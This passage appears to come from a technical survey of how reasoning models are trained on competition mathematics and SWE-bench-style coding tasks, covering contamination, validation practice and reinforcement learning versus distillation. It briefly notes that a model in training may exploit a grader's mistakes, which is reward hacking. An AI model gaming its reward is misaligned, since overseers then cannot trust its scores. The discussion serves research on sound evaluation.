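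### DeepScaleR

DeepSeek did not release R1's training problems, but in early 2025 Luo, Tan and colleagues published the training set, code and logs for DeepScaleR, a much smaller project. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written solutions, and improved it with reinforcement learning.

They collected AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, AMC problems from before 2023, and two existing collections of competition problems, Omni-MATH and Still. For AIME and AMC, they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract the final answers from solutions published by Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition students. They removed duplicate problems by comparing embeddings, and checked for overlap with the tests they planned to use. They also dropped every problem whose answer the algebra library SymPy could not check, because using a language model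 as the judge would have slowed training and made the rewards less reliable. About 40,000 problems remained. At most 1,200 of them could have come from the 40 years of AIME, which had no more than 30 questions a year, so nearly all came from other contests.

Training took 3,800 hours of computing on A100 chips, at a cost of about $4,500. The scores rose on all five tests:

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
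|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.8% | 43.1% | 14.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.9% | 73.6% | 10.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.3% | 50.0% | 6.7 |
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 87.8% | 5.0 |
| Minerva Math | 26.5% | 30.2% | 3.7 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, surely a far larger model, had scored 40.0% on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR's result was therefore strong evidence that cheap reinforcement learning on past competition problems could greatly raise a small model's score.

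The two largest gains were on AIME and AMC, the contests whose problems from earlier years were in the training data. We would expect this if practice on a contest's old papers helps most with its newer ones, but the evidence is weak because MATH-500 had less room for improvement and the 14.3-point gain on AIME is only about four questions.

### Rewards for proofs

SymPy can check a number or a formula but not a proof. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of R1's 26,000 mathematics problems for the same reason. Leaving out proofs excluded much of the olympiad literature, including most IMO problems. It also meant that models could score well without being able to justify their answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Developers have since trained models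 on proof problems in three ways.

One way is to rewrite the problem so that it has a short answer. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) collected 540,000 problems from the AoPS forums, 260,000 of which were originally proof problems. A language model turned each proof problem into a question that has a definite answer and should require similar techniques. The new questions had no answer key, so the researchers had two reasoning models write many solutions and treated the most common answer as correct. They used the solutions that reached that answer for fine-tuning, and the answers could also be used to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. But if the two models tend to make the same mistake on a problem, the answer treated as correct will be wrong.

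The rewriting can also remove the hard part of a problem. In an example from *RIMO* (2025), a test made from olympiad problems, the original task is to prove that several circles pass through one point. The new version asks how many points the circles have in common. A model could easily guess "one" without knowing why.

A second way is to translate the problem into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way. Far too few problems had been written in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million of them into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned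 from the attempts that Lean accepted. It lost one point for each step in a proof, which favored short proofs.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score, although this took days of computing. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants of the problem and trained on those first. It made the variants from the question alone, without the answer, so the training was part of solving the problem, although training on close variants of a test question would normally count as contamination.

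Lean guarantees that a proof is correct, but not that the problem was translated correctly into Lean. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives a simple example in which some children share 12 candies, each child gets 4, and the problem is to find the number of children. The Lean version required only a number that divides 12, so a model could prove that the answer was 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Such errors mattered less for AlphaProof, because a mistranslated statement is still a statement to prove or disprove, but they matter a great deal when the reward is meant to show that a model found the right answer.

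The third way is to have another model grade the proof. Guo and colleagues had avoided this for R1's reasoning problems because a model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Shao and colleagues tried to make the grader harder to fool. They took 17,503 proof problems from AoPS, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a grader by reinforcement learning to predict these scores. If the mathematician's score was s and the grader's was s′, the grader's reward was

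$$1-|s'-s|$$

so a grader that gave 0.5 to a worthless proof earned only half the reward.

A grader could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing errors that weren't in it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the errors the grader listed were real, and made the result part of the grader's reward. The average quality of the grader's reports, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

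The finished grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. The proof determined 76% of the reward, and the rest depended on how accurately the model assessed its own work. Using a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Human experts graded these proofs, so the scores did not depend on the grader used in training. But the Putnam problems had been public for almost a year when the paper came out, so the contest's date does not rule out contamination.

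### AIME 2024 as a validation set

Luo and colleagues also plotted their model's AIME 2024 score throughout training, as Guo and colleagues did for R1-Zero. Developers need to track a model's progress on separate problems because the training reward can be misleading. Yu and colleagues found that it often correlated little with accuracy on other problems. The problems used to track progress form a validation set, which should be separate from the held-out test.

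NVIDIA's software library for reinforcement learning includes a ready-made setup for DeepScaleR. *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.deepscaler* (2025) loads Luo and colleagues' problems for training and AIME 2024 for validation, with 16 copies of each AIME question to reduce noise. Anyone who uses the setup sees AIME 2024 scores while the model trains, and can use them to decide when to stop, which version to keep and which settings to try next. The practice has continued, and *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) reports scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for eight versions of a model saved during training.

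Choosing model versions by their AIME scores is the "hill-climbing" that Hochlehnert and colleagues described, though it adds no AIME questions to the training data. With 16 attempts at each of 30 questions, the standard error from random sampling is at most 2.3 percentage points. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions with errors of this size and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4 points too high on average.

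The same applies to choices between methods. Yu and colleagues add their techniques one at a time and report the AIME 2024 score at each step: 30% for plain GRPO, then 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and finally 50%. Chance could easily explain the step from 41% to 42%, and they recommend that technique mainly because it makes training more stable. When hundreds of teams adopt the methods that did best on the same 30 questions, the field slowly adapts to those questions, even if no single team does anything wrong.

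The effect is much smaller than that of training on the answers. Choosing among a few dozen versions can add a few points, but it can't teach a model to solve AIME problems, and it is very unlikely to account for most of R1-Zero's 62-point rise. The effect matters most when one method beats another by only two or three points, which is common in papers about training methods.

The remedy is to set aside some training problems and use them, instead of the test sets, to choose which version of a model to keep. *AIPO* (2026) did this, testing every method on the set-aside problems every ten steps and keeping the version with the best score. The set-aside problems must also be new to the model, and such problems can be hard to find. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried to build a validation set from the 4,500 MATH test problems that are not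 in MATH-500, but had to discard 1,304 of them, nearly all because they were in DAPO-Math-17K. It also considered AIME 2022 and AIME 2023, but 54 of those 60 questions were in DAPO-Math-17K too.

### The same problems in every dataset

Overlaps like these are common because most training sets draw on the same few contests and websites. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset with five others built by different teams, including DeepScaleR's and DAPO-Math-17K. Its embedding plots show that the five cover much the same range of problems. The paper describes the usual practice as collecting existing problems again rather than creating new ones.

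They took most of their problems from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site for mathematics. As a result, about 83,000 of their 103,000 problems appeared in none of the other five sets. The pool they started with contained 2.9 million questions, all from the training portions of public datasets. When they searched it for questions from common tests, they still found matches for 90% of the questions in AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, 77% of MATH-500 and 34% of OlympiadBench.

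For each question in the pool, the search found the five closest test questions, and a language model judged whether any of them matched. If one did, He and colleagues discarded the pool question. The method was much like the two-step filter that Yang and colleagues had proposed in 2023.

The 90% figure is much higher than the 3 in 30 AIME 2024 questions that Xu and colleagues found in a web crawl by matching characters. He and colleagues searched different text and also counted much looser matches. One of their examples pairs an AIME 2024 question with a question about the number of routes across a 20-by-20 grid. The AIME question uses an 8-by-8 grid and asks only for the routes that change direction exactly four times. The two need different methods, and the answer to one doesn't help with the other. In another example, both questions ask for the largest amount that can't be made exactly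 with coins worth 3, 5 and 9 in the pool question, and 6, 10 and 15 in the AMC question. The amounts are 7 and 29, and the AMC question then asks for the sum of the digits, which is 11. Someone who had worked through the first would find the second easier, but would still have to solve it.

Many of the matches were therefore probably similar problems rather than leaked ones. Such over-caution is sensible when building a training set, because throwing out an uncontaminated problem does little harm. But the 90% figure is not a good estimate of the share of AIME 2024 questions that had leaked.

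He and colleagues then kept only the harder problems and had R1 solve each one three times. They used a problem only if all three answers matched each other and the original answer, where there was one. The whole process cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and took 127,000 GPU hours on H20 chips. DeepScaleR's entire training run had cost $4,500. This difference helps explain why most teams reuse old contest problems instead.

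Reuse also means that some teams train on problems that others use as tests. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests models on all 90 AIME questions from 2022 to 2024, after checking for exact copies in its own set of 1,000 training problems. That test is reasonable for those models, but it would overstate the ability of a model trained on DAPO-Math-17K, which contains most of the questions from 2022 and 2023. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that removing overlaps with that dataset and with its own validation data leaves 2 AIME questions from 2022, 4 from 2023, and all 30 from both 2024 and 2025.

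### Does a later year stay held out?

The dataset builders seem to have been careful about dates. Luo and colleagues used AIME problems through 2023 and tested on AIME 2024. Guo and colleagues took their mathematics problems only from competitions before 2023. *KACE* (2026), which collects notes for a model instead of changing its parameters, similarly uses 90 older AIME problems for practice and validation and tests on AIME 2025.

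The main reason to treat the later year as held out is that its questions did not exist when the earlier exams took place. R1's results also support this view. The pre-training data of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, ended in July 2024, before that year's Chinese national olympiad. On a benchmark made from that olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%. On AIME 2024, the scores were 79.8% and 39.2%. If R1's improvement over DeepSeek-V3 had come mainly from memorized AIME questions, it should have been much smaller on the olympiad.

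The main objection is that reinforcement learning is only the last stage of training. AIME 2024 took place months before DeepSeek-V3's data cutoff of July 2024, so its questions and solutions could have been in the pre-training data even though none were among R1's practice problems. Guo and colleagues deleted about six million mathematical texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution. But they acknowledge that this does not catch paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated.

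The evidence is more direct for Alibaba's Qwen models, which many of these projects start from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each AIME 2024 question, and it completed 6 of the 30 word for word. It completed none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. DeepScaleR's starting model was built on a smaller model from the same series. So even if Luo and colleagues removed every AIME 2024 question from their own data, they could still be training a model that had seen some of them.

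The resemblance between new contest problems and old ones matters less if the goal is to predict how well the model will do on next year's AIME, because next year's questions will reuse old ideas too.

A later year's competition is therefore held out only if its problems were kept out of reinforcement learning, the model's pre-training data ends before the competition took place, and the developer did not use it to guide development. For DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 meets only the first of these conditions. AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place after the release of the model that DeepScaleR started from. When He and colleagues ran both models themselves, DeepScaleR scored 12.9 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 but 4.8 points higher on AIME 2025.

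## 2025 to 2026: distilling expert solutions into model parameters

Competition problems can be used to improve a model in two ways. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the solutions of a stronger teacher model. In reinforcement learning of the kind used to train R1-Zero, a model learns from its own successful attempts. Both methods change the model's parameters so that it can solve in one attempt problems that previously required a stronger model or many attempts. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve problems it previously could not solve even with many attempts.

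### Learning from a teacher's solutions

Distillation on written solutions fine-tunes the student model on the teacher's text. Every word provides a training signal, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives only one reward for a whole attempt.

Guo and colleagues released the best-known distilled models alongside DeepSeek-R1. They collected about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning problems with solutions they had checked, and used them to fine-tune six open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate R1. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the 32-billion one 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. At 32 billion parameters, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, which brought a Qwen model to only 47.0%.

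Far fewer examples can be enough for a model that already knows a lot. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1K, a set of 1,000 problems chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on it in under half an hour on 16 chips. The model went from solving 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions to solving 15, or 17 when they made it keep reasoning for longer. A thousand solutions can't contain much of the mathematics needed for AIME, so the model probably knew most of it already and learned to apply it in long, careful solutions.

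Weaker student models seem to need many more examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 29.2% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of model-written reasoning, and 62.5% after fine-tuning on 1.2 million.

DeepMath-103K (He et al.) includes three R1 solutions for each problem, so developers can use the same dataset for distillation, with the full solutions, or for reinforcement learning, with just the final answers.

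### Making rare successes common

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@16 is

$$1-0.9^{16}\approx0.81$$

If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and reinforcement learning uses 16 attempts per problem, there is an 81% chance that at least one succeeds and gives the GRPO update something to reinforce. Suppose training eventually raises the success rate of a single attempt to 81%, the same chance the model previously had with 16 attempts. Its score on a test of such problems would rise from 10% to 81%, although it could already solve each of them occasionally before training.

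Training can also make a model stop solving problems it could solve before. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 10% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@k can never exceed 50%. The base model's pass@k exceeds 50% at seven attempts and approaches 100% with a few dozen. The base model is therefore more useful to someone who can check a hundred attempts, even though the trained model is better when only one answer is wanted.

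### Do base models catch up?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on school and competition mathematics. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and were allowed up to hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem.

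The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests as the number of attempts, k, increased. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 questions that the trained model could solve. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

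Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested.

Guessing may exaggerate the base models' lead on AIME, but it can't explain the whole result. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that picked integers at random would solve 64% of the questions at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions that each model had solved. For AIME 2024, they found at least one sound solution for five of the base model's six questions, leaving out one unclear case, and for four of the trained model's six. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

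### ProRL and longer training

Another objection is that these training runs were too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, as Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 and used 136,000 tasks: DeepScaleR's 40,000 mathematics problems, plus programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They kept GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that the model would not settle on one kind of answer too early, and updated the reference whenever progress stalled. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours.

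Average pass@1 rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. NVIDIA's researchers argued that reinforcement learning can substantially extend a model's abilities in areas where its earlier training was weak, and that Yue and colleagues had tested areas where that training was strong.

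Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?*. Four of them had also worked on the NVIDIA model. They gave the starting model and the ProRL models the same 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance could explain some differences in both directions, but it would be very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

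The gains were mostly where NVIDIA's researchers had expected them. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle the first ProRL model kept its lead at every number of attempts. But many of the largest improvements were in reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

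On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the questions at least once in 8,192 attempts, and ProRL solved 83.3%. This comparison is weak evidence about reasoning, because random guessing would solve almost every question in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models give less varied final answers than their starting models, which would reduce the number of questions they solve by luck.

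They also compared the two ways of training, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the DeepMath-103K problems for both. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model did better, scoring 66.9% against 55.2%. Across six tests, fine-tuning never reduced the number of questions the model could solve, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four and increased it on the two AIME exams. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models from different companies, because the starting model and the problems were the same.

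### Problems that the starting model never solves

Researchers can test for new abilities more directly by using only problems that the starting model fails. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, searched DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR's training set for problems that small open models could not solve in 1,024 attempts. They removed problems with answers that are hard to check, and kept only those for which one of two stronger OpenAI models reproduced the official answer. This left 181 problems. Each trained model's test consists of the ones its own starting model failed:

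| Trained model | Method | Problems its starting model failed | Share it solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

Even the low figures may be too high. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 tries, and a 64% chance of solving it in another 1,024. Some problems would therefore have counted as solved without any training. DeepScaleR and ProRL had also trained on one of the two collections that the test problems came from, so they had probably trained on some of these problems and still couldn't solve them.

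Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the comparison with the distilled models is not like for like, because those models had different starting points and training. Still, the gap is large and agrees with the controlled comparison by Wu and colleagues.

The gap probably arises because reinforcement learning has no correct solution to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems from which the model most needs to learn something new. It separates problems that a model solves easily from those it barely solves and those it never solves, and proposes a curriculum to get past this limit. Training on a teacher's solution avoids the difficulty because the student doesn't have to find the solution first.

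### Replies in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what this means. Training usually makes about eight attempts per problem. If only one succeeds, the model's estimated success rate is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise it, but can make the model's solutions less varied. Pass@256 across all problems may therefore fall even while the model learns to solve some new ones.

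They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training set, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the loss that Yue and colleagues described may therefore come from training for too long on problems the model already solves.

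In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO learns nothing from these, so Chen and colleagues gave each failed attempt a reward of −1, which made those particular mistakes less likely and left more probability for other approaches, including correct ones. On the harder tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. They then built a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025 the results were:

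| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| New method | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

The ten-point gain at k = 256 amounts to three questions, and on the three other tests the new method scored within half a point of the base model. The experiments show that reinforcement learning need not shrink the set of problems a model can solve, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model, but they are weaker evidence that it can enlarge that set by much.

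Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no problem is strictly unsolvable, only too rare to solve within a given number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how better use of old skills can bring such problems within reach. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The whole solution succeeds with probability

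$$0.6^{20}\approx0.00004$$

or about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds about 12% of the time. The model has learned no new step, yet it can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before.

This account fits much of the evidence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites 2025 studies in which models learned through reinforcement learning to combine skills from pre-training, but says it is unclear whether they can learn completely new ones. On RandomCalculation, a set of freshly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards took a model past its base model's ceiling. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a problem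 is to the limit of the base model's ability.

Yue and colleagues seem to be right that ordinary training runs mostly improve reliability. Their stronger claim, that the base model sets an upper bound, doesn't hold in general, since several experiments have found problems that only the trained model solves.

### On-policy distillation

Imitating a teacher has a weakness of its own. The student trains on the teacher's text, but at test time it has to continue its own, which may contain mistakes the teacher would never make. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the solution and the teacher score it word by word. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, a paper on training language agents, use a typical version:

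1. The student writes a solution to a problem.
2. For each fragment of that text, the teacher computes the probability that it would have written the same fragment at that point.
3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t|y_{<t})-\log\pi_{teacher}(y_t|y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

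where $y_t$ is the t-th fragment, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability and $\pi_{teacher}$ is the teacher's. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over solutions that the student writes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the same idea as a reward for each fragment, which is positive if the teacher finds the fragment more likely than the student does and negative if the teacher finds it less likely.

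In the circle problem from DAPO, for example, GRPO would reward an attempt that wrote $2\sqrt6$ instead of $6\sqrt2$, because the final sum is the same. But suppose the student writes the wrong "2" with probability 0.5, and a good teacher gives it a probability of only 0.01. The reward for that fragment is

$$\log(0.01/0.5)\approx-3.9$$

and training makes the mistake less likely. If the student had written the correct "6" with probability 0.2 and the teacher had given it 0.9, the reward would have been about +1.5. The student therefore learns which step was wrong even when the final answer is right. It can also learn from a problem on which all its attempts fail.

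According to *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this detailed feedback is why the method needs fewer attempts than reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. But the student still has to produce something close to a good step before the teacher can reinforce it. To save computation, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two models only on the 16 fragments to which the student assigns the highest probability at each point. If the teacher assigns a high probability to a fragment outside those 16, training never directly makes that fragment more likely.

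Zhong and colleagues combine the two ways of learning from competition problems. They first train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher by GRPO, using DAPO's problems for mathematics, and then train smaller students by on-policy distillation from that teacher. The students' performance in mathematics soon levels off well below the teacher's, and using 7,000 training problems instead of 1,000 doesn't help. Zhong and colleagues suspect that problems from a single field are too similar for the students to keep learning from them.

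### Contamination inherited from a teacher

A teacher model trained on a test question may pass on what it learned, even if the developer removes that question from the student's training problems. For example, He et al. removed test questions from DeepMath-103K before R1 wrote the solutions, but R1's pre-training data may have included AIME 2024 questions.

The AIME question about paths on a grid that change direction exactly four times shows how this might happen. One solution splits each path into five straight stretches. A teacher that has memorized this solution might use the same idea on other grid problems, where the student would learn it. A filter that compares questions would miss this. With on-policy distillation, the teacher doesn't write any text that a filter could search.

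Researchers have measured inherited contamination, but in rather artificial settings. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teacher models on the test questions of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They then trained student models on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, using both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities for each option. A tiny student built on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 73.9% on GPQA. The same kind of model trained on medical questions without the contaminated teacher scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing.

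Some of the medical questions resembled GPQA questions, which might have raised the student's score. But the student still reached 69.2% when Mansurov and colleagues replaced the medical questions with RACE, a set of English reading-comprehension questions that has almost no overlap with GPQA. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student, which is closer to the models developers use today, reached only 39.4% with the medical questions.

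That experiment trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, which contain much more information than its written answers. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) also tested written output in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 teacher on GPQA, had it answer 3,000 general questions, and trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on the answers. The student's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%. With a teacher that had not trained on GPQA, the score stayed at 26.3%. When the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers, the student of the GPQA-trained teacher reached 29.8%, compared with 28.3% for the student of the other teacher.

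These gains are small for a test of 198 questions, where the standard error of a single score is about 3 points, and most of the results come from one training run. Some of the improvement on GPQA could also reflect a general skill at multiple-choice science questions rather than inherited test answers. In a parallel experiment with ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the teacher trained only on the separate training questions, and the same small student still gained between 5 and 7 points.

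Neither experiment used AIME or SWE-bench. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a student's score on either benchmark rises when its teacher has memorized the test but writes solutions to other problems.

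## December 2024 to 2026: coding tasks built like SWE-bench as training environments

The 19,000 training issues that Jimenez and colleagues released with SWE-bench included neither installed copies of the projects nor tests to run on a new patch. A model could therefore imitate the human fixes but could not test its own.

SWE-Gym, which first appeared in December 2024, is a collection of 2,438 runnable tasks that closely follow SWE-bench's design (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*). Other groups then built tens of thousands of tasks, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) cites a project that showed how to build about a million.

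### Building a runnable task

Most groups follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a project with many accepted fixes and a good set of tests. Pan and colleagues searched for popular Python projects with more than 500 pull requests and more than 100 contributors, and found 358.
2. Find an accepted pull request that resolved an issue and changed the tests. Separate the fix from the new tests.
3. Go back to the code as it was just before the fix, install the other software it depends on, and save everything as a Docker image, a package that runs the same way on any suitable computer.
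4. Add the new tests and run them, then apply the human fix and run them again. Keep the task only if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. Record the tests that pass both times as well.
5. Hide the fix and the new tests from the model.
6. Give the model the issue, and let it read files, edit them and run commands. When it finishes, put the hidden tests back and run them. The reward is 1 if the failing tests now pass and no other recorded test has broken, and 0 otherwise.

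In the SymPy example from SWE-bench, any patch that makes kernS return the right expression would earn the reward, even if it looks nothing like the human fix.

Hiding the fix takes care because a project's saved history may include later versions that contain it. The pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which starts from six million pull requests, runs commands at the start of each task to remove this later history.

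Installation takes the most work. Pan and colleagues had 64,689 candidate tasks from their 358 projects, but set up only 11 of them, partly by hand. Setting up those 11 projects took about 200 hours of human work, and the finished images fill 6 terabytes. Later groups mostly looked for ways to avoid this work.

### Commits and inserted bugs

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built 8,135 tasks from commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history. Many commits have no issue attached, so a language model wrote one from the code change and the failing tests. A model also wrote tests for commits that had no suitable ones. The model-written issues seem to have worked as well as real ones. A model trained on 400 solutions to tasks with real issues solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.8% for a model trained on the same number of solutions to tasks with model-written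 issues.

For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) installed each project once and then made hundreds of changes meant to break it. Sometimes a program made a small change, such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator. In other cases a language model inserted a bug, rewrote a function from its description, or undid an old pull request. About half of these changes broke at least one existing test, which gave 50,137 tasks across 128 projects. The whole set cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work.

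### A reward without running the code

Reinforcement learning on software issues did not have to wait for installed projects. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta, rewarded a model for writing a patch that resembled the human one. They collected 11 million pull requests and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the patch has the wrong format}\\ 2M/T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

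where M is the number of characters that a standard text-comparison function matches between the two patches, and T is the total number of characters in both. GRPO then turned these rewards into updates, as it does for mathematics problems.

This reward can score a wrong fix above a correct one. Suppose the human fix is "if x is None:". The line "if x == None:" nearly always does the same thing in Python and gets a similarity of 22/26, or 0.85, while "if x is not None:" does the opposite and gets 26/30, or 0.87. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage correct solutions that look different. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model almost never produced one, so it had little to learn from.

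Even so, the training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 5.4% to 34.8% in a test where it received the right files and had one attempt. Much of the gain came from formatting, because the original model wrote a patch in the required format only 12% of the time, compared with 96% after training. A version fine-tuned on written solutions had equally good formatting and scored 29.6%, so reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by about five points.

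### A model that writes its own bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, removed the need for human-written issues. One model plays two roles. In the first, it explores an installed project, works out how to run the tests, inserts a bug, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. In the second, it sees which test checks were removed and has to repair the code so that the original tests pass.

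A successful repair earns +1 and a failed one −1. The reward for inserting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity checks}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If one repair attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 1 − 1.8/8 = 0.775. If half succeed, it is 0.1. The formula therefore favors bugs that the model can repair occasionally, which are also the most useful ones for GRPO-style training. However, rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well. The instructions mattered more. When told only to insert a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, and it learned more when told to delete large pieces of code or reverse old changes.

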